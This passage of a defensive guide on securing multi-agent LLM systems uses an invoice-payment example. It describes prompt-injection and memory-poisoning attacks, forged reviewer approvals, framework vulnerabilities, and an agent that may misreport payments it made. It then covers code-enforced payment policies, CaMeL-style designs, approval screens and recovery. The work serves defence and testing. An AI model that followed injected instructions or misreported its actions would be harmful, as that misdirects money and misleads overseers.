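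ForcedLeak affected Agentforce customers who had the Web-to-Lead enquiry form switched on. Again, this was a hosted service, the attack needed just one agent, and the researchers only demonstrated it. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output on 8 September 2025.

Both cases show that a list of approved destinations needs upkeep. Someone has to check that the company still controls every domain on it and that none of the sites forwards requests or lets strangers post content. An agent that answers questions about invoices rarely needs outside images, so turning them off is simpler.

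The NSA recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only certain addresses and methods. But a proxy may not help when an attacker can read from a permitted destination. In another case in the NSA's guidance, a user had given GitHub's MCP server access to all of their code repositories. An agent could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. The data never left GitHub, so a proxy rule that allowed GitHub would have let it through. A token limited to one repository would have prevented the leak.

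Payer's confirmation email to Marlow Print needs the same care, because Payer's job includes sending email. If a model writes the message, the message can include anything from the shared list. Code could instead fill in a fixed template with the invoice number, amount and payment reference, and send it to the address in the supplier database. The email then could not include a competitor's prices, though it would also be less personal.

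### Flaws in framework code

Some attacks on agent systems don't depend on fooling a model. The frameworks are ordinary software, and their bugs have ordinary fixes.

Microsoft (2026) reported one such attack, AutoJack, in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building prototypes with AutoGen. AutoGen Studio runs on the developer's computer, and a development version could start MCP servers there. Three weaknesses combined:

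- It trusted connections from the same computer. A browser operated by an agent on that computer counts as local, and so does the code in any web page the browser opens.
- It skipped the login check for MCP connections, even when the developer had turned logins on.
- It started whatever program the connection named, without checking that the program was an MCP server.

A hostile web page could therefore run programs on the developer's machine as soon as an agent opened it. The page's own code made the connection, so the attack would have worked even if the model resisted every prompt injection. A filter could have helped only by keeping the agent away from the page.

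The table compares AutoJack with four other flaws. The CVE numbers are identifiers from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Role of multiple agents | Exploited? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJack in AutoGen Studio | Builds from the main GitHub branch with the MCP feature, before commit b047730; no release on PyPI, the Python package site | None; the demonstration used one browsing agent | Demonstrated only | Commit b047730 |
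| CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector | Before 0.14.1 | None; this is a tool for testing MCP servers | Disclosed by researchers | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2025-3248 in Langflow | Before 1.3.0 | None | Yes | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-68664 in LangChain's core package | Before 0.3.81, and 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 | None | Demonstrated | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2025-64439 in LangGraph's checkpoint package | Before 3.0.0 | None | Demonstrated | 3.0.0 |

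Langflow, a visual tool for building agents and workflows, had a function that checked whether a user's code was valid. The check ran parts of the code and didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run programs on it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. Version 1.3.0 requires a login for the function. A company that can't update at once should at least take the server off the public internet.

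The LangChain flaw resembles SQL injection. LangChain can save its internal objects as text, marked with a special key. It did not distinguish these objects from ordinary data containing the same key, so an outsider's data could be loaded as a trusted object. Under the default settings at the time, this could expose secrets such as access keys for other services. The fixed versions escape the key in ordinary data to keep it separate from objects, much as a parameterised query separates values from commands.

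LangGraph had a flaw in how it loaded checkpoints, which are saved copies of the shared state. One storage format could run code when loaded, and older versions of LangGraph could fall back to that format when the text contained certain invalid characters. An attacker had to get crafted data into the saved state, which is realistic when agents store text from outsiders. The attacker could then take over the program itself, whereas memory poisoning normally works by misleading a model.

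None of these flaws required several agents, but a multi-agent system can make the damage worse. If all four agents in the invoice system run in one process, a flaw in the framework gives the attacker Payer's credentials along with Reader's, because the separation between the two agents exists only inside the program the attacker controls. Running Payer as a separate process under its own account would preserve some of that separation. Microsoft similarly advises running agents that browse the web under a different account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine.

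Connectors also have ordinary software bugs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. One of Padilla's findings was a document-search server that inserted the search text directly into an SQL query, a flaw that developers have been able to prevent with parameterised queries for decades.

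Prompt injection can let an attacker reach such a bug, because a model supplies the agent's search text and may have taken it from a hostile email. A draft by an individual contributor to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, would therefore require MCP servers to treat every tool parameter as untrusted. A model that better resists prompt injection would make this attack harder, but it wouldn't fix the query, and an attacker who could call the server directly wouldn't need the model.

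Fixing a framework flaw requires an update, so a company has to know which versions it runs. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with its version and patch history. Microsoft warns that standard inventory software can miss Python packages that developers installed themselves. AutoJack affected only people who had built the program from its source code, and a list of released packages would also have missed those builds.

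## Enforcing limits on actions outside the model

Even with patched software and narrow credentials, a hijacked Payer can request a payment to the wrong account. To stop such payments, a company can use ordinary code to approve or reject each payment the model proposes.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces this idea to the reference monitor, a concept from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor is a mechanism that every action must pass through, that the programs it controls can't alter, and that is small enough for people to check thoroughly. In the invoice system, the company could move the payment credential from Payer to a separate payment program that contains no model. Payer would send requests to this program, which would pay or refuse. If Payer kept the credential, an attacker who hijacked Payer could avoid the check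 by calling the payment service directly.

### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

Safin and colleagues measured how much protection this kind of check adds. In their four-agent LangGraph pipeline, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor play the roles of Reader, Reviewer and Payer. They ran 60 tasks (36 safe, 24 unsafe) covering 13 types of action, each with three random seeds, for a total of 180 trials per condition.

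With protection switched on, an action needed a single-use signed approval, which is a code that software computes from the task and its permitted scope using a secret key. The action also had to pass a policy check on the action itself and the data involved, regardless of what the agents had written.

In one attack, which the paper calls memory poisoning, a routine that forged an approval for every task replaced the Validator. The routine never called a model, so it was certain to approve 100% of unsafe tasks. That figure doesn't show how easily an attacker could corrupt a real reviewer, but the attack does test what happens once a reviewer is corrupted. In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, which a genuine Validator had to handle.

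| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks the reviewer approved | Unsafe tasks that ran | Safe tasks that didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging routine replaces the reviewer | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forging routine replaces the reviewer | Signed approvals and policy check | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Signed approvals and policy check | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
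| Forged approval in a document | Both checks and a filter | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The two checks stopped every unsafe action even though the reviewer stayed compromised. In a separate test against an attacker who held the signing key, signatures alone gave no protection, and the policy check alone worked as well as both together. This test used only one seed, with 60 trials per condition, but the result makes sense because anyone with the key can sign anything.

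Signatures can still stop an attacker who lacks the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, though the experiment didn't test this. They don't help when an honest reviewer believes a deceptive email and approves a fake invoice.

The 0% result for unsafe actions depends on having the right policy. The main policy copied the labels the researchers used to score the tasks, so the experiment tested enforcement, not whether anyone could write a good policy. The researchers also wrote a separate list of permitted actions and data without using the labels. This list matched the labels on all 60 tasks and let no unsafe action through. But the same team wrote the tasks and the list, and a real company's policy will probably have more gaps.

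The Validator refused so many safe tasks because of the forged document. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is probably due to chance, since the two checks run only after the Validator approves something and can't make it approve more.

To reduce these refusals, the researchers added another model call to filter claims of earlier approval out of the Researcher's summary. The filter cut refusals of safe tasks to 7.4%. With the suspicious claims gone, the Validator approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, and the policy check blocked all three. The forged approvals were blatant, so the filter might do worse against subtle ones. The policy check doesn't have this weakness because it never reads the document.

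### What the code has to check

The code has to check the details of each request as well as checking it against a list of permitted actions and data. The list alone wouldn't protect the payment to Marlow Print, because paying a supplier is permitted whichever account receives the money.

Aljumaily and colleagues compared four monitors using 33 attacks that would each cause an unauthorised effect:

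| What the monitor checks | Attacks it would let through |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool is on a permitted list | 27 of 33 |
| The details of the request, simply | 18 of 33 |
| The details of the request, carefully | 6 of 33 |
| Whether the request fits permissions tied to the user's task, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 of 33 |

Simple checks can miss, for example, an address that merely ends like an approved one. The strictest monitor also blocked most of the attacks that fooled two small Qwen models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. This test used fixed attacks, so an attacker who studied the monitor might do better. In the simulations, the attacks that still got through used permitted actions with false content, such as a misleading report saved in the right place.

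Some rules, such as a limit on the payment amount, can be checked from the current request alone. Others depend on earlier events, such as whether the payee appeared in a trusted record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes these kinds of rule and treats judgments about the meaning of free text as beyond its monitors. Code can't judge, for example, whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is reasonable, although it can check whether 2,000 brochures arrived.

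*ToolFence* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces rules about where sensitive values come from. A value such as a payee has to match something that the designated source tool returned during the current session. If that tool hasn't run, the monitor refuses the request. The monitor also counts how often the agent has used each permission and reserves a use before sending the call, so that two simultaneous requests can't both take the last one.

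Someone has to write and maintain these rules. *NOMOS* (2026) proposes a tool that automatically turns a company's written policy into code. It compares this with having a model read the whole conversation before every action that changes data. In airline customer-service simulations, the model-based check increased running time by 74%, whereas a check in ordinary code takes microseconds. Staff should still read the generated rules, because a rule that misstates the policy will cause the same error every time it is applied.

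### A payment policy for the invoice system

Suppose Payer sends the payment program five fields: the supplier, invoice number, order number, account and amount. The program looks up the company's own records and pays only if the request passes every rule:

| Rule | Condition for payment |
|---|---|
| Order | The order belongs to this supplier and is open |
| Account | The account matches the one on file for the supplier |
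| Amount | The amount is no more than the value of the goods the warehouse has logged for the order, minus all earlier payments and reservations |
| Duplicate | The company hasn't already paid this supplier for this invoice number |
| Review | Reviewer has approved exactly these five fields, and no earlier payment has used that approval |
| Employee | An employee has approved the payment if payments on the order would exceed €5,000 in total, or if the account on file changed in the past 60 days |

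If a request breaks a rule, the program holds the payment and notifies an employee. The agents can't change the supplier, order or warehouse records. The €5,000 limit applies to the whole order so that agents can't avoid it by splitting an invoice.

Here is how the policy handles the honest invoice, a changed bank account and a false amount:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Marlow Print's honest invoice for €4,180, payable to account 55300417 | The program pays |
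| An email names account 90261148, and all four agents accept it | The program holds the payment because the account doesn't match |
| Someone changed the account on file to 90261148 last week, and the email matches it | The program asks an employee because the change is recent |
| The invoice says €41,800 | The program holds the payment because the goods are worth €4,180 |
| The invoice says €4,180, but only 1,800 of the 2,000 brochures arrived | The program holds the payment because the goods are worth €3,762 |
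| Marlow Print agreed by phone to a €180 discount, but the invoice still says €4,180 | The program pays €180 too much |

The policy stops payment to a false account given in an email, even if every model treats the account as genuine. It protects less well when the company's own record is wrong, because an attacker could change the account there and then wait 60 days. The company should therefore also have an employee confirm every account change by phone when it happens.

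The discount case shows that code can check an amount only against facts the company has recorded. The overpayment is at least small and goes to the real supplier. *Trident* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, gives a similar example involving a caterer's invoice. Its monitor takes the account from the vendor's record but can only cap the amount, because no trusted record contains the price the caterer should charge. A company that keeps orders and delivery records can set a much tighter limit.

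### Designs that stop outside text from choosing actions

The payment policy covers only payments, so an email could still lead an agent to run an unnecessary query or tell a supplier something confidential. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the broader principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, the system should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

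They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the attacker controls only the results | The agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email | The agent can't add a step later |
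| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document | Details that don't fit the answer disappear |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | The values that the reading model extracts | The planning model can't see those values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the outside text arrives | Values, and which of the program's branches runs | The program has to anticipate every case |
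| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The action that the model chose from the message | The answer can miss details of the request |

If code enforces these restrictions, they can work even when the models are easy to fool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific jobs. They doubt that a general-purpose agent based on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

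#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. In the invoice system, its planning model might write a program that extracts the account number from the email, looks up the account on file, and pays if they match. The model that handles outside data would read the email and return the number. An interpreter runs the program, records which sources influenced each value, and checks each tool call against policy before making it.

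CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program. The text can still determine which existing branch runs, for example by making the account numbers match or differ. It can also supply a false value, so the payment policy is still necessary. The guarantee relies on correct tracking. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the current interpreter can miss some indirect influences, such as when a value depends on an untrusted condition.

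Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL meant to protect requests between agents as well. It splits each request into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees the message but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. None of the researchers' attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

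The proof covers teams in which one agent calls another and gets an answer back. It doesn't cover shared state, so it wouldn't apply to the invoice system's shared list. The same idea could work there if the software kept trusted instructions and outside data in separate fields and preserved each value's source, but nobody has yet extended the proof to shared state.

How much CaMeL lowers task success depends heavily on the model. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended system. On a test of multi-step industrial work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success for those two by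 less than one further point.

Most of these failures came from writing the program too early. A tool's output might show that the agent needs another step, but the program has no branch for it. Programs also sometimes used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch, as could happen when an agent couldn't find the requested dates and returned figures for nearby ones.

#### AgentSys

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more flexibility in *AGENTSYS* by letting the main agent plan as it goes. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs from the result. A temporary worker agent, with its own context window and no access to the main agent's memory, reads the tool's raw output and fills in those fields, so the main agent never receives the raw output. The worker is then discarded. Before a worker can call a tool that changes something, a separate model checks whether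 the call fits the user's request.

| System, running on GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.78% | 3.25 million |

AgentSys matched the undefended system's completion rate but used about four times as many tokens. Isolation provided most of the protection. Without the model that judges tool calls and the step that cleans suspicious text, the attack success rate was only 2.19%, though task completion fell to 56.1%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the full system completes as many tasks as the undefended one because its main agent has less irrelevant text to read. GPT-4o-mini is old and weak, which probably makes CaMeL's drawbacks look larger than they would with a current model.

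Requesting specific fields gives less protection than it seems to. The code that receives the worker's answer checks only that it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. It doesn't reliably enforce the list of fields, and a text field can carry an attacker's instruction. When an automated attacker kept refining its attempts, its overall success rate rose to 2.06% and reached 6.94% on banking tasks. For the invoice system, code should also check each field's type and exclude free text wherever possible.

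### Limiting which agents can call each other

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) proposes ControlValve, a defence against control-flow hijacking. The researchers also found that having a model check whether each call is relevant to the user's goal was not enough.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve, which works in two stages. Before the task starts, a model uses trusted information to draw a graph of permitted calls and write a plain-language rule for each. While the task runs, a program blocks any call that isn't in the graph, and a second model judges whether each permitted call follows its rule.

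Only the check in code does not rely on a model's judgment during the run. If the model that writes the graph permits too much, the excess permissions remain for the whole task, so a company with a stable process should write the graph by hand.

The fake bank change would still pass the code's check because it follows the normal order of agents, so the company also needs the payment policy.

### What a human approver needs to see

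Many companies rely on a person to catch what the software misses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask users to approve actions during a run.

An approval is useful only if the approver can tell what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, which sounds harmless because the approver can't see where the file's contents came from.

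They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
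| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Users who saw more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. Reorganising the same facts may also have helped, but each screen had only 20 users, so the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, users approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real approvers might do worse, since a person who sees one fraud in a thousand payments has less reason to be alert than a volunteer who sees one in two.

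When a bank account has changed, the approver's screen should show the exact payment, the old and new account numbers, and the source and date of the change. The payment program should take these facts from the company's records rather than from a summary by Payer, because a hijacked Payer could write a reassuring summary.

### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests carefully when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the approval request didn't clearly explain what approving it would do.

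A company can save its employees' attention for decisions that need it by having code refuse forbidden actions, permit low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this common arrangement and sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. For example, an agent could read an order without approval but would need approval to pay a recently changed account.

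An attacker can also wear reviewers down by having an agent ask for approval repeatedly. Suppose an employee wrongly approves a bad payment 10% of the time, independently for each request. After ten requests, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If code automatically refuses any further requests after the second, the chance is 19%. Aljumaily and colleagues propose such a limit. In their simulation, human approval without a policy check failed every time against a compromised model that kept asking, though they assumed the reviewers' error rates rather than measuring them.

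### Making sure the decision takes effect

Software can also carry out an action after the approver rejects it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, 2026) replayed public workflows built with n8n, a popular automation tool. In 4 of 59, the action went ahead after the user pressed Reject. Three never checked the user's answer, and the fourth's rejection branch wrote "Approved" to a record.

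Approvals can also get lost or go out of date. In one version of the CrewAI framework, half of the approved actions in the test (336 of 672) didn't run after the workflow paused and resumed. Using the Agno framework, Deng and colleagues approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead in all four cases.

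The invoice system's payment program should therefore check each payment against its rules immediately before paying, even if an employee approved it earlier. The approval should cover one exact payment, so that any change to the account or amount requires a new decision.

### Whether strict rules make agents less useful

Companies often buy agents to handle cases nobody planned for, and strict rules can make them less able to do so. CaMeL fails some tasks for this reason. Jha and colleagues go further and argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems, because the freedom that helps an agent finish a difficult task can also help an attacker.

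How serious this conflict is depends on which decisions the rules restrict. The payment policy restricts only the payment, not how Reader interprets a badly scanned invoice or how Reviewer weighs an explanation for missing brochures. If 3% of 1,000 monthly invoices broke a rule, employees would have 30 to check and the system would still pay the other 970. Most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied already follow predefined steps, so their owners would give up little by enforcing those steps in code.

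Rules can also prevent accidental mistakes. In tests that *NOMOS* reports, 36.8% of an undefended agent's data-changing calls broke the written policy, even on a lenient reading of one of its clauses. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks in code could raise the share of tasks an agent completed. Without them, the agent sometimes made a forbidden change that made the task impossible to finish correctly.

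The objection is stronger for requests like "deal with whatever the caterer's email asks for", where the agent must read the email before it can plan. *Trident* lets the agent change its plan but limits how much information it can get from outside text. A model without tools reads the email and answers the planning model's questions from a fixed set of options. Each answer uses up part of a budget measured in bits, and a yes-or-no answer uses one bit. Signals such as a refused tool call count against a second budget.

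If the two budgets together allow B bits and everything else stays fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^B courses of action. Ten bits would allow at most 1,024. Some of these could still be harmful, so each action must also comply with a policy that the administrator wrote in advance. The proof of these limits is computer-checked.

On a new set of tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads, *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more than any other defence in the comparison. None of the tested attacks succeeded when a person approved some actions. A company can therefore let an agent do some replanning without giving outside text free control over it, although many tasks still fail.

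If a user tells an agent to "do what this email says", no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants. A company that wants to allow such requests can let the agent prepare drafts and do other work that is easy to undo, and have an employee carry out any step that is hard to undo.

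## Testing a system and recovering after a compromise

A payment policy can look complete and still have a gap, such as an old program that calls the payment service directly. Tests can find many of these gaps before an attacker does. Some attacks will still succeed, so the company also needs a way to repair the damage, which depends on records it must start keeping before an attack.

### Planning a test

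A test of the invoice system needs a specific claim, such as "a person who can only send us email can't cause a payment to an account that isn't on file". The claim that the system is "secure" is too vague to test. Yang and colleagues say that a threat model should specify the attacker's position, what the attacker controls and for how long, and which property needs protecting for whom. Writing this down also shows what the test leaves out, such as dishonest employees in this example.

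The test should run on a copy of the system, with a test mailbox and a payment service that moves no real money. Everything else should match the live system, including the models, the permissions and a memory full of realistic notes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A supplier name such as "Test Supplier 1" could reveal to an agent that it is being tested.

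### Following a marker through the system

In the first round, the tester can plant harmless markers instead of attacks, with a different one in each untrusted source, such as the email text, the tracking page and the supplier web form. A marker can be an invented reference like "lot QX-7719". A model may drop the reference when it summarises, so the tester should also plant an invented fact, for example that the brochures were printed in Aarhus.

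The tester then runs ordinary invoices through the system and searches every context window, shared store, message and tool call for the markers. If the designer's map shows Payer receiving only checked numbers, but the marker "Aarhus" appears in Payer's context window, either the map or the code is wrong. Finding no marker is weaker evidence, because text can influence an agent without leaving recognisable words. The test should also continue into later sessions, after the original email is gone, to find markers that survive in memory.

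In the second round, the tester replaces the marker with a simulated attack, such as an email that moves Marlow Print's payments to an account the company controls. For each attempt, the tester records how far it got:

1. Did the text enter the system?
2. Did it reach the model that requests payments?
3. Did that model request the wrong payment?
4. Did the payment program allow it?
5. Did the money move?

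The last answer has to come from the test bank's own records, because an agent can report a payment it never made or leave out one it did.

### Removing one connection at a time

To measure the architecture's effect, the tester repeats the attacks with either the shared list or one link between agents removed. The models, tools and attack texts should stay the same. Payer still needs another source for the payment details, because a system that can't pay anyone would also make no wrong payments.

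Here are invented results for 100 genuine invoices and 100 fake bank changes, with the payment policy switched on throughout:

| Design | Genuine invoices paid correctly | Attack text reached the model that requests payments | Model requested the wrong payment | Test bank paid the wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents with the shared list | 95 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Four agents, but Payer receives only checked fields | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
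| One agent with all the tools | 96 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

The second-to-last column shows that the first design depends heavily on the payment policy, so a mistake in the policy would be much more serious there than in the second design. This difference isn't visible in the last column, where all three designs look equally safe. The second-to-last column also suggests that the shared list makes the attack more effective, because the four agents requested 20 wrong payments and the single agent only 5. That difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 9 points. With only 20 attacks per design, the same rates would give 4 and 1, and chance could easily explain the gap.

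The first column is included because a system could stop every attack by refusing every invoice. A defence that cut the 95 to 60 would probably cost the company more than it saved, or lead employees to switch it off.

When an attack succeeds, the tester also needs to know why. Yang and colleagues recommend drawing the run as a provenance graph, with arrows showing the data, decisions and delegations each event depended on. The graph shows only a possible cause, so the tester should replay the run with the suspected message removed. Models can give different answers to the same input, so this usually takes several replays.

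### What published evaluations can support

Few published studies make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that tested at least one effect a single agent could also show, only six ran a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team of agents, but not whether using one agent would have been safer.

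Of the 36 works on effects with no meaningful single-agent version, such as collusion, 12 kept the team and varied the connection in question. (Some works belong to both groups.)

Thirteen of the 44 calculated an attack success rate, but they measured different events under that name, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. The audit recommends using names like "per-message" or "per-run" attack success rate and defining which event counts as a success.

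Many of the works also leave out details that readers need to judge whether a result applies elsewhere. Only 32 give information about the models, and 18 give the exact number of agents. Twenty record full traces of their runs, but only one of these turns its traces into an explicit dependency graph.

In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents stayed fixed, and the other two allowed limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. This matters little for the invoice system, which always has the same four agents. But there is very little published evidence on systems that bring in outside agents through A2A, where a new agent has to gain trust and may later need to have it withdrawn.

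Baek and colleagues found similar gaps in 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials. Most of the evidence came from single agents, and few of the studies tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. Baek and colleagues also reviewed 11 benchmarks, but ten of these came from studies in the same group, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

### How to read a zero

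A result of zero failures is most useful when it comes with an upper bound on the true failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

In the LangGraph experiment by Safin and colleagues, the policy check let no unsafe actions through in 72 trials. If all 72 trials are treated as independent, the upper bound on the rate at which unsafe actions get through is about 4%. But the trials were 24 tasks, each run three times with different random seeds, and runs of the same task have a lot in common. If only the 24 tasks count as independent, the bound rises to about 12%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

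If attacks were common, even a 4% success rate would be far too high for a system that pays thousands of invoices. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% of attacks succeed, the company would need to run about 3,000 independent attacks with none succeeding. Running the same 24 tasks 125 times each would produce 3,000 trials, but would reveal little about kinds of attack not covered by those tasks, which a real attacker would look for.

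When ordinary code makes the decision, the company can check it by reading the code as well as by running trials. For example, a programmer can confirm from a few lines that the payment program compares two account numbers and refuses to pay when they differ. Testing then mainly has to check that every payment goes through that program and that nobody can change the account on file. A model's refusals cannot be verified by reading code, so the company has to rely on the number and variety of its trials.

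### Recovering step by step

Suppose the company had not yet introduced its payment policy when the fraudster's November email left a false note in the agents' memory. In January, Payer sent €4,180 to account 90261148, and Marlow Print has now phoned to ask where its money is. The recovery has six steps:

1. **Stop writes.** Pause the agents and make every shared store read-only, so that no new summary can copy the false account number. Save a copy of the stores and logs before changing anything.
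2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel Payer's access to the payment service and email, along with any credentials it passed to other agents. The fraudster never had these credentials, but a run that has already read the note could use them to make another wrong payment.
3. **Find everything derived from the bad entry.** Start from the November email and follow the logs forward to every note, summary, decision and payment it influenced. The designer's map shows where the text could have gone, and the logs show where it did go.
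4. **Restore or rebuild the state.** Either return to a copy from before the email or remove the affected entries and recreate the useful ones from clean sources.
5. **Reverse outside actions where possible.** Ask the bank to recall the payment, pay Marlow Print, and correct any false confirmation emails. Nobody can recall a competitor's prices once a stranger has read them, so a leak may also mean notifying the people affected.
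6. **Retest.** Send the same email to a repaired copy of the system, search its memory for the false account in several wordings, and run ordinary invoices. Restore the credentials only when these tests pass.

Deleting the November email would barely help, because Payer never read it. Deleting the note in memory would help more, but the January run also added "Paid €4,180 to account 90261148" to the shared list. If the summariser turned that entry into a new note, the memory now contains what looks like confirmation from the company's own payment system. An agent that finds this note next month would have stronger evidence for using the wrong account than Payer had in January.

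Lin and colleagues list other places where traces of a deleted entry can survive, including chat logs, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from experience, and unfinished plans. In a multi-agent system, the false information may also have reached agents created during the run. Yang and colleagues summarize this as "containment is not recovery", and found that researchers test recovery less directly than they test prevention.

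### How well recovery methods work

The simplest method is to restore the whole memory from a snapshot. Restoring an October snapshot would remove the false note and everything derived from it, including undiscovered copies, but it would also discard more than two months of genuine notes. Lin and colleagues describe ChronoMem, a system that restores snapshots and then checks that the agent behaves consistently with the older memory. It doesn't attempt to reverse actions in outside systems, so the bank transfer would remain.

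Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back data that the company had rightly deleted. The system should therefore apply the current deletion and access rules to the snapshot's memory before restoring it. For example, if a customer asked in December for their data to be erased, restoring the October snapshot must not bring that data back.

LinEra, another system in the survey, deletes selectively. It records every source that the model could see while writing a note, and treats the note as derived from all of them. When someone deletes a source, the system uses cryptography to make the protected contents of every recorded descendant unreadable. A test on ten long conversations, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B writing the notes, measured the effect of deleting 1% of the conversation turns:

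| What each note summarised | Notes erased | Question-answering score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

The scores were measured before the system rebuilt any of the missing notes. Deletion destroyed much less useful memory when notes had a narrow scope, because each note depended on fewer sources. This is another reason for the invoice system to store one fact per entry, so that removing one bad email doesn't erase most of its information about a supplier. But the test measured only the useful memory lost through deletion, so it doesn't show how well a system recovers from an actual attack.

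A third method traces which actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps the work that has independent support, and redoes the rest. Lin and colleagues report that it improved immediate recovery and lowered cost, but that some faults came back. The method also requires someone to diagnose the fault first. In the invoice example, the diagnosis took two months and a phone call from the supplier.

A company can test its recovery with the same markers it used to test for attacks. It plants the Aarhus fact in one copy of the system, lets the agents work for a while, deletes the fact and then asks about it. It asks the same questions of a second copy that never received the fact. If the first copy mentions Aarhus more often than the second, some trace of the fact survived the deletion. The tester should also inspect the remaining entries directly, because a later search may return a note that today's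 searches miss.

### The logs that recovery needs

Investigators can't trace a bad entry through events that nobody recorded. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) says of such evidence: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." For the invoice system, the company would need at least these records:

| Record | What it lets an investigator find |
|---|---|
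| Every write to shared state, with the agent, time, old value and source entries | Notes and summaries that came from the November email |
| The entries in the context window at each model call | Decisions that the false note could have influenced |
| Messages, delegations and newly created agents, with their permissions | Other agents that received the false account number |
| Every tool call, with the outside system's own reference number | Payments and emails that may need reversing or correcting |
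| Policy decisions and human approvals, with the exact details shown | Whether a rule was missing, wrong or bypassed |
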